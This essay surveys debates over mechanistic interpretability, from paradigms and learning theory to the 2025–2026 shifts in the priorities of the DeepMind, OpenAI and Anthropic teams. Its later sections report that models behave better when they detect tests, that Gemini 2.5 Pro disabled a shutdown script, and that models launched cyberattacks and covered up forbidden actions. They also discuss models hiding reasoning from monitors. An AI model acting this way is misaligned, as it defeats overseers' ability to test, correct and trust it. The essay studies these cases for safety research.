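In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) made the choice between explanations less subjective by trying to turn them into short proofs of the networks' accuracy. Neither of the earlier explanations gave a useful guarantee on its own. They then found further structure in the neurons and wrote a fuller explanation that partly combines the two. The resulting proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on reorderings of five objects, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. The other 55% may work differently, or the proof may be too loose to cover them.

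### Does the field have a paradigm?

Kuhn is better known for his account of how sciences develop, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A *paradigm* is a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. A new field is *pre-paradigmatic* until its members settle on a paradigm. They then do *normal science*, solving puzzles within the paradigm. Results that don't fit are *anomalies*. If enough anomalies build up, the field enters a *crisis*, in which people question its basic assumptions. The crisis may end with a new paradigm.

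Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that mechanistic interpretability, which people often call pre-paradigmatic, has had a paradigm from the start, taken from computational neuroscience and connectionism (the study of minds as networks of simple units). Researchers got from there the idea that networks represent things, and that a representation can extend over many neurons and overlap with others. The methods are similar too. Hubel and Wiesel looked for the inputs that most excited neurons in cats' brains in 1959, as interpretability researchers now do with artificial neurons, and neuroscientists were switching off brain regions long before anyone ablated an attention head. Both fields also regard finding a neuron for a famous person as a contribution, such as the Jennifer Aniston neuron in neuroscience and the Donald Trump neuron in interpretability.

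Within this paradigm, Sharkey identifies two smaller ones, which he calls waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, showing that networks contained any interpretable structure was an achievement. Polysemantic neurons caused its crisis, although neuroscientists had known of something similar, "mixed selectivity", since perhaps 1998. The second wave began in 2022 with superposition and sparse autoencoders, and by mid-2025 he thought it was also in crisis. Its anomalies include the lack of a definition of a feature, the splitting of features as dictionaries grow, and "feature absorption", in which, for example, a dictionary item for words beginning with S fails to respond to one of those words because that word has its own item. Researchers also could not explain why features have the geometry they do, or say what it means for one representation to span several layers. The crisis was finally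 brought on by a study from Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which found that autoencoder features detected harmful intent in prompts less well than simpler methods.

Sharkey hopes that parameter decomposition will resolve the anomalies. It would make mechanisms the basic unit and define a feature as any property of the input that activates a mechanism. The geometry of features would then follow from what the mechanisms must do with them. elsiejang1's *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science* illustrates this with the days of the week, which lie on a circle in some models, supposedly because a mechanism performs cyclic computations on them. That guess may be wrong in some models, since Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B counts forward through weekdays by ordinary base-ten addition. Sharkey said the method was not yet scalable or robust enough to show that it worked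 in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues have since applied it to an entire small language model.

Several people objected in the comments on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. Adam Shai thought parameter decomposition sounded much like the second wave, with parameters in place of activations. A commenter with a neuroscience background pointed out that nearly every experimental science turns things up and down to see what happens, and that many of the borrowed ideas date from a time when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped. Another complained that Sharkey had left out most other research on explaining AI. People who work on that research divide the field differently. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an "intrinsic" paradigm, on which only models designed to be explained can be explained, from a "post-hoc" paradigm, on which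 black-box models can be explained too.

Daniel Tan argued the contrary view a year before Sharkey's post, in *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024). Tan cites Kuhn's remark that research without a paradigm amounts to gathering facts more or less at random, and gives lesion experiments on microprocessors as an example. Sharkey and Tan disagree less than their titles suggest, since both are dissatisfied with the concepts researchers have. One commenter proposed the term "pre-good-relevant-paradigm". Sharkey doubted that the answer matters much in practice.

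Cammarata wants researchers to return to "rapid normal science" on neurons because he thinks they misread the anomalies that drove them away. If he is right, flaws in one image classifier and in the tools for studying it largely caused the crisis that ended the first wave, and the second wave set out to solve a problem that was much smaller than it seemed.

A shared paradigm wouldn't give the field a theory, because researchers could agree on what to study and how to study it and still be unable to predict any circuits.

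### Learning mechanics

Some researchers think that a theory must explain how mechanisms arise in training. Biologists have long taken a similar view of organisms. Frank (2025), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, quotes the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's line that "nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution", but adds that the line leaves out how trial and error designs a circuit.

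*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes a mathematical theory of training called learning mechanics, which would be to mechanistic interpretability what physics is to biology. Like much of physics, it mainly describes averages and other summary quantities, because tracking billions of individual weights seems hopeless.

One of its successes concerns *sharpness*, which measures how steeply the loss curves in its most curved direction. Take a single weight *w* with loss ½*sw*², where *s* is the sharpness. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weight to

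new *w* = (1 − η*s*) × old *w*

If *s* is greater than 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, so *w* overshoots the minimum by more at every step. With a learning rate of 0.02, the limit is 100. Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained three architectures on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with several learning rates. They computed each step from the whole dataset. The sharpness rose to about 2/η in each case, then stayed at or just above it. Theorists can explain why it stops there. Once the weights start to overshoot, the oscillation itself pushes the network towards flatter regions. They can't yet explain quantitatively why the sharpness rises in realistic networks.

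This prediction is precise, but sharpness is one number for a whole network and doesn't describe individual attention heads. Other results are closer to what interpretability researchers usually assume, which is that training has put something inside the network for them to find. Theorists have worked out when this is true for very wide networks. If the network's outputs are scaled up enough at the start, training is "lazy", meaning that the outputs improve a great deal while the hidden activations barely change. A circuit diagram of such a network would mostly describe its random starting weights. Training is "rich" if the outputs are scaled down instead, and the hidden activations then adapt to the data.

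Researchers also tend to assume that networks acquire mechanisms as separate pieces. In networks with the nonlinear functions removed, this is provable under certain starting conditions. If a pattern has strength *s* in the data, and the network has so far learned it to strength *m*, then in the two-layer case

rate of change of *m* ∝ *m*(*s* − *m*)

When *m* is tiny, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to *s*, then levels off as it approaches *s*. The network therefore learns the strongest patterns first, each in a fairly sudden jump. For example, a network learning about living things would separate animals from plants before it separated birds from fish.

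Learning mechanics is still far from predicting the attention heads that identify an indirect object. Its proponents agree that learning a feature requires activations to change, but not on what else it means. They also expect their theory to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, which could include the networks that interpretability researchers understand best. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, expects less unity and treats deep learning theory as a family of overlapping programmes with different assumptions. A theorem about lazy training, for example, may explain why a wide network converges but not how its features form.

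### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes which solutions learning favors when many settings of the weights give nearly the same loss. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient λ. Around a good solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. With one weight and a loss of *w*², that volume is an interval of width 2√ε, so λ is ½. A loss of *w*⁴ is flatter near its minimum, so the width is 2ε^¼ and λ is ¼. If ε is 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2. A solution with a lower λ is considered simpler in this theory, because a larger share of nearby weights do almost equally well.

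For a Bayesian learner with *n* training examples, the preferred solution is the one with the lowest value of

*nL* + λ log *n*

where *L* is the loss per example. The first term grows faster, so accuracy eventually matters more than simplicity. Suppose one solution has a loss that is lower by 0.01 but a λ that is higher by 1. The learner should switch to it when 0.01*n* overtakes log *n*, which happens at about 650 examples.

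Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of prediction in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using the toy network whose feature directions can form a pentagon. For networks with two hidden dimensions, they showed that training can pause at regular polygons, and they used the formula to predict which arrangements would dominate at different sample sizes. As the data increased, the solutions they sampled from the Bayesian learner moved from arrangements with higher loss and lower λ to ones with lower loss and higher λ. Ordinary training moved in the same direction. That agreement is encouraging because nobody trains real networks in the Bayesian way, and the formula doesn't strictly apply to the usual methods.

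In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer transformer language model without MLPs, and used the estimates to divide training into stages. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then learned longer common phrases, then formed heads that attend to the previous token, and finally formed induction heads. Changes in λ can therefore show when a circuit forms, but the researchers still had to examine the model's internals to identify the circuit.

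### Computational mechanics

Physicists developed computational mechanics in the 1980s to study what a system must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. For example, a source might endlessly repeat a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point and sees a 1 should assign probability ⅔ to its being the fixed 1 and ⅓ to its being the random bit. If the next symbol is also a 1, this second 1 must be the random bit, so a 0 will follow. At every step, an ideal predictor needs only these probabilities, called its belief state, and the rules for updating them.

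Shai, who objected to Sharkey's post, had by then tested whether transformers track belief states. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on text from sources they had designed. One source had three hidden states. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs an ideal predictor can reach by reading this source's text form a fractal. The researchers calculated the coordinates of these points from the source alone and predicted that a linear map could recover them from the transformer's activations. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal after training, but not before.

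Another source produced two random bits, then their exclusive-or. Some of its belief states imply the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. The transformer's activations differed between these states, although it was trained only to predict the next token.

The linear map is a kind of probe, so the fractal doesn't show that later layers use the beliefs. An ideal predictor updates its belief one token at a time, but an attention layer processes all the earlier tokens in parallel. In a follow-up, *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues changed the equations for updating beliefs to allow for this. The new equations predicted a one-layer transformer's attention pattern and several of its internal vectors in detail.

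This programme comes closest of all of these to predicting a circuit before anyone finds it. But the researchers wrote the process that generated the data. Nobody knows the hidden states of the process that produces English text, or whether a model of practical size could track them. The researchers also base their predictions mainly on the data and the architecture, and assume rather than show that training finds a good solution.

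### What does training select?

Circuits that form during training can be compared to organisms competing to survive. Suppose two circuits contribute *u* and *v* to an output that should equal 1, and the loss is ½(*u* + *v* − 1)². Gradient descent pushes both contributions up in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − *u* − *v*. If *u* grows quickly to 0.9 while *v* is still near zero, the push on *v* falls to about a tenth of what it was, because the faster circuit has removed most of the error that would have trained the slower one. Something like this seems to happen in modular addition networks, which start with traces of many circular representations and end with a few. Those that remain tend to be the ones that had the strongest signals and gradients at the start.

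CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, began with this Darwinian picture and came to think that it takes the hardest part for granted. In the example, *u* could itself be the sum of two smaller contributions and the gradients would be the same, so they don't show where one competitor ends and another begins. The essay argues that the picture's predictions depend heavily on what counts as a circuit and as its environment, and that the obvious choices don't seem consistent with each other. It also contrasts two pictures of where circuits come from. Training might cut away most of what is there at the start ("prune"), or circuits might form out of something that contained none ("precipitate").

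CarolusRenniusVitellius offers an incomplete way forward, based on the intuition that the parts of a circuit survive or disappear together. Researchers would look for parts that training selects together and call those a circuit. This doesn't rely on what a person finds meaningful, but it may group parts in unexpected ways. If training strengthened a name mover and the heads that oppose it at the same time, they would belong to one circuit even though they push the answer in opposite directions.

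### Can a finished network be explained without its history?

Many circuit researchers don't think they need to answer any of this. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. Someone can work out what a compiled program does without knowing who wrote it or how many drafts it went through.

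How a single network came to be doesn't seem to be part of how it works. If Olah's team had matched every weight exactly when they rebuilt the curve detectors by hand, the copy would have worked the same way as the original, despite its different history.

But people who reverse engineer programs know how compilers usually lay out functions and pass values between them, and they would work far more slowly without that knowledge. Interpretability researchers have no comparable knowledge of what training usually produces, which is partly why they have to search for the parts of each network. The comparison also fails for networks that don't exist yet. A developer who wants to know whether a change to the training data will give the next model a particular circuit has no weights to inspect. Experience with similar models may help, but if the next model is different enough, the developer needs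 a theory of what training does with the data.

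## Should the field still aim at complete understanding?

Fully explaining an existing network is a distant goal, and so is predicting the circuits of a network that nobody has trained yet. Since late 2025, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have said that complete understanding is no longer their main aim. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, thinks the field should still aim for it.

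### Why DeepMind's team changed course

In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and seven colleagues explain why they stopped trying to reverse engineer whole networks. They now look for problems that matter for whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, turns out well. They use whatever method works on those problems, even if it doesn't involve examining the model's internals.

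Several of their reasons are technical. Self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Autoencoders leave part of each activation unexplained, and larger dictionaries keep revealing new concepts in what the smaller ones missed, so the unexplained part isn't just interference between overlapping features. Current models also produce long chains of reasoning, call tools and read the results, and every token they produce becomes part of the next input, so a circuit for predicting one token covers very little of the process.

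The team thinks of a network as legible structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy heuristics that also help its performance. In the team's view, interpretability researchers have succeeded with the legible structure but have got almost nowhere with the heuristics. The team is willing to leave the heuristics unexplained, or just to bound how much they matter.

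The team also has more to study than it used to. Before 2025, people had often predicted that models would behave differently when they detected a test, but had seen hardly any examples. Commercial models now do this. The team wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI is two to five years away.

They call complete reverse engineering one bet among several and argue that an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. They do not claim that it is impossible or that everyone should stop attempting it.

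### Proxy tasks

The team worries most about research that feels productive but isn't. To guard against this, they propose proxy tasks, which are tasks on current models with measurable results that indicate progress towards a goal nobody can test directly. For example, developers will want to know whether future models are safe, but they can't learn this from tests if the models behave well only when tested. Researchers can't experiment on future models, but they can try to stop a current model from behaving differently when tested. A proxy task is good if success would convince the researcher that they were closer to the goal.

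Their main example of what goes wrong without proxy tasks is their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt activations for a given number of active items. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a lower error made possible, or how low it had to be. They learned more when they tried to use the autoencoders. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable items would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. They mention one partial exception, a study of classifiers for personal information, in which the autoencoder still lost on English text. Attempts to use autoencoders to make models forget things also went badly.

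Autoencoders have helped people find things they weren't looking for. Researchers studying why models make up facts found features that seemed to be active only for people and things the model knew about. Pushing activations along these features' directions made a model invent answers about unfamiliar names, or say "I don't know" to easy questions. The researchers concluded that autoencoders are good for discovery, but that someone who already knows what they want to study should build a dataset for it instead.

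They also want ambitious reverse engineering to meet the same standard, which they admit is more controversial. It should have to show results on tasks, and a low approximation error wouldn't count as one. They define tasks broadly, so the demand is less severe than it sounds. Finding a hidden goal that someone else trained into a model counts, and so does predicting the effect of a change to the prompt. Wang and colleagues' prediction that an extra sentence about Mary would make GPT-2 small answer "John" seems to qualify, though the DeepMind team would question the choice of model, since they consider GPT-2 small too remote from current systems. Their objection to relying on reconstruction error alone seems justified, given that Heap and colleagues' autoencoders often reconstructed random networks about as well as trained ones.

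A proxy can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss a model that deceives people more carefully. The team recommends regularly attacking one's own proxies, but a researcher who hasn't thought of the more careful kind of deception won't know to test for it.

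### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's leading example of useful research without deep understanding comes from Anthropic. In the company's usual alignment tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Making the tests more realistic would have been difficult, partly because the model can detect text written by a language model. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic changed the model's activations instead. The best method they found was a simple relative of Zou and colleagues' that needed only two contrasting prompts. In general, such a method subtracts some multiple α of the direction in which the two prompts' activations differ:

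new activation = old activation − α × (activation on prompt 1 − activation on prompt 2)

Subtracting the direction that separates a prompt suggesting a test from one that doesn't should make the model act less as though it were being tested. With this direction subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time. Directions from autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on autoencoders. Nobody had identified a circuit that explains how the model recognises tests.

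It isn't clear what the 8% measures, however. Suppose the direction stood partly for "this is a test" and partly for "behave well". Subtracting it could then cause misbehaviour that would never have happened outside a test. The DeepMind team raises this possibility and doubts that it explains the result. But they also report that several other directions completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone. Those directions may have suppressed only the talk while the model still recognised the test, or the direction that produced blackmail may have done something extra. Deciding between these explanations would require finding out what each direction changes inside the model. So Anthropic could build the tool with very little understanding, but needs more to be sure what its result means.

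In another case, the team explained a model's behaviour without using its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and had been told that it would shut down partway through. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning, and it seemed to be confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. This method was quick and convincing, but it depended on the model writing down its actual reasons.

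### The case for carrying on

Gao replied four days later with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he describes as his own opinion, not OpenAI's. One of his arguments is that understanding a mechanism can settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model is scheming. He compares testing behaviour to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message reveals a little, but the programmer's overall picture may still be wrong. A proper debugger shows the program's state directly, and programmers who start using one often find that they had been making several false assumptions at once.

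His other argument concerns AGI, which he expects to be very different from current models, so he values knowledge that will still apply to it. People who fix software by changing settings until it works don't know when it will break again. Similarly, a direction that suppresses test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 might fail in a later model, and someone who doesn't know why it worked wouldn't be able to predict the failure.

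Gao disagrees that ambitious work lacks feedback. He says researchers can test descriptions of features by replacing the network's activations with the values the descriptions predict and measuring how much performance drops, as Goodfire's November 2026 study of neurons later did. They can test circuits with causal scrubbing or something stricter. Gao says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised, so researchers have to use weaker ones and gradually tighten them. He worries that incentives discourage this, because a circuit that passes a harder test may look no more impressive than last year's, and he wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

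These measures don't really meet DeepMind's demand, because they test whether an explanation is true of the network, not whether anyone can use it. For example, Gross and colleagues' account of how small networks pick the largest of four numbers is accurate enough to support proofs but has no obvious practical use. Conversely, the steering direction for Sonnet 4.5 was useful before anyone could explain it.

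### Networks trained to be readable

Gao's main evidence of progress is his team's work on weight-sparse transformers, which are new language models that the team trains with most weights constrained to be zero. Each neuron in these models has only a few connections, which a researcher can follow, whereas each MLP neuron in an ordinary transformer reads from every entry of the residual stream.

The circuits are much smaller as a result. The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. Gao says his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. He also says a person can often understand one of these circuits fully in a day.

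Gao's team also tested the circuits slightly more strictly. Wang and colleagues took their replacement averages from sentences built on the same templates, so the averages could still carry information about the template, such as the fact that a name is about to come up. Gao's team averaged over all kinds of training text, which removes that information. This test is still weaker than full causal scrubbing.

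Gao's team trained these models from scratch, so they haven't explained GPT-2 small or any other existing model. A network trained under a tight constraint may also solve a problem differently from an ordinary one. Zhong and colleagues reported something like this when they fixed a small transformer's attention and found the "pizza" algorithm instead of the "clock". Gao guesses that his team could extend the method to existing models, perhaps by training a sparse model alongside one and linking their representations for a narrow range of text. He also concedes that neurons picked at random from a sparse model are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

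He also doesn't expect weight sparsity itself to scale to the largest models, so he and the DeepMind team mostly agree on this point. He hopes to work up to those models in stages. A fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, might reveal recurring patterns that would make the next model easier to interpret. This plan is reasonable if large networks are built from the same patterns as small ones, but the evidence on universality is mixed.

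### Could anyone hold all the detail?

One commenter on Gao's essay asked what "full understanding" would mean. If it means that a person could answer any question about the model, the commenter considered it out of reach, because models absorb much of the world's detail and no one can hold it all in mind. A weaker standard is that the person could answer any single question, given enough time. But to be certain of the answer, they would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could overturn it, which again requires knowing all the detail. Gao could instead settle for good reasons short of certainty. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this standard, but thought that self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer made it hard to meet in practice. The commenter also saw little reason to call that goal ambitious rather than pragmatic.

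The first two steps seem right if a person has to do the understanding. ARC avoids them by dropping that requirement. The last step is less convincing. Someone who accepts strong but imperfect evidence can still try to account for as much of a network as possible, whereas DeepMind's team is content to leave the messy part unexplained. That difference affects what people work on, even if neither side ever finishes.

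In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a more general version of the objection, arguing that complex systems resist explanation in terms of their parts, and that an account of a huge model short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out most of what the model does. Kästner and Crook's comparison with biology supplies an answer. Organisms are complex too, and biologists have found a great many mechanisms in them, though they have no complete account of any animal. Their record is a good reason to think mechanisms are worth looking for, but it gives little support to the hope of explaining everything.

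Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether explanations might hold only for particular kinds of input. The circuits that fail on close variants of their own task suggest that this is possible. If so, "complete understanding" might be a set of separate explanations that together cover all the relevant inputs, with no single account of the network. Researchers would then need a way to tell which explanation applies to a new input.

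### Curiosity and payoffs

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to DeepMind's essay for a different reason. He thinks that asking how each project will have an impact steers people away from important discoveries, because those usually come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. Ngo also fears that work aimed at practical safety problems will drift towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

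Rohin Shah, whom the DeepMind team credits with reaching many of its conclusions first, replied that most progress in the world comes from modest improvements and that such improvements could substantially reduce the risks. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that people now worry about.

DeepMind's essay is partly compatible with Ngo's view. The team disagrees internally about how much undirected research there should be, and recommends periods of free exploration, ideally about two weeks, followed by a search for a task that confirms the findings. Two weeks is very short for the kind of science Ngo has in mind. Lindsey's team at Anthropic works more loosely. The steering result began when someone wondered what would happen if they made the model act as though it were in real use. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey finds tasks helpful for checking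 a result at the end but not for guiding the work. A set target might have done harm here, because someone trying to raise the misbehaviour rate could easily have found a direction that simply made the model behave badly.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's team had also changed its priorities. Its main project had been to break models into interpretable components and describe how they interact, with full understanding as the long-term aim. The team now puts more of its effort into work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned thinking that they don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic science, much of which now concerns how models think and generalise, described at several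 levels of abstraction.

Part of the motivation is that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading the reasoning takes little effort and worked very well on Gemini's shutdown problem, so its declining reliability strengthens the case for looking inside models, though not necessarily for understanding them completely.

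*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) is an example of the newer work. The method trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary text and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that text alone. A more accurate reconstruction means the text contains more information about the activation. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Training doesn't directly reward the text for being readable or true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. The descriptions also cover what an activation contains but not how the network computed it, so they aren't mechanistic explanations by the stricter definitions of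 "mechanistic".

Anthropic also wants help explaining why its models have done harmful things, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Such behavior is hard to explain. When Anthropic investigated recent cybersecurity incidents, it found no single root cause. It found that biased reasoning had declined across its released models, and it suspects that changes to the training environments caused the decline. Its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Gao could fairly cite this as a case where a debugger would have been useful, but nobody has one that works on such a model.

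### Disagreements about facts, time and purpose

Some of this dispute is factual, including whether anyone could explain nearly everything in a large network. There is little disagreement about what existing methods can do, since even Gao says they score zero on the strictest tests, but people disagree about the prospects. Cammarata wrote in October 2026 that the outlook may be far better than he had feared, because he thinks most neurons are understandable as they are. The DeepMind team expects the messy heuristics to remain a problem.

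Another question is whether understanding carries over to future systems better than practical techniques do. Gao assumes that AGI will look very different from current models, while DeepMind's team expects the first dangerous systems to be fairly similar to them. If the team is right, practice on today's most capable models is good preparation. A commenter who sided with Gao added that practical techniques may also fail because training a model against a monitor encourages it to hide what the monitor detects. Bailey and colleagues' attacks on monitors make that worry credible. The commenter thought that someone who understood the cause of a problem could correct it at the source, but no one has yet shown this on a large model.

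People who agree on all of that could still choose differently because they expect AGI at different times. If complete understanding is achievable but would take 15 years, it would be worth a great deal to someone who expects AGI in 30 years, and very little to someone who expects it in three and cares only about being ready. They could also have different purposes. A scientist who wants to know how networks work has a reason to study the messy heuristics even if doing so never prevents an accident, though the DeepMind team thinks this scientist should also test their ideas on objective tasks.

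A researcher's best choice also depends on what everyone else is doing. In December 2025, the DeepMind team believed that most of the field favoured curiosity-driven basic science, and argued that a few more people should move towards practical work. Anthropic's team has since done so, which makes the argument for a newcomer to do the same weaker than it was a year ago.
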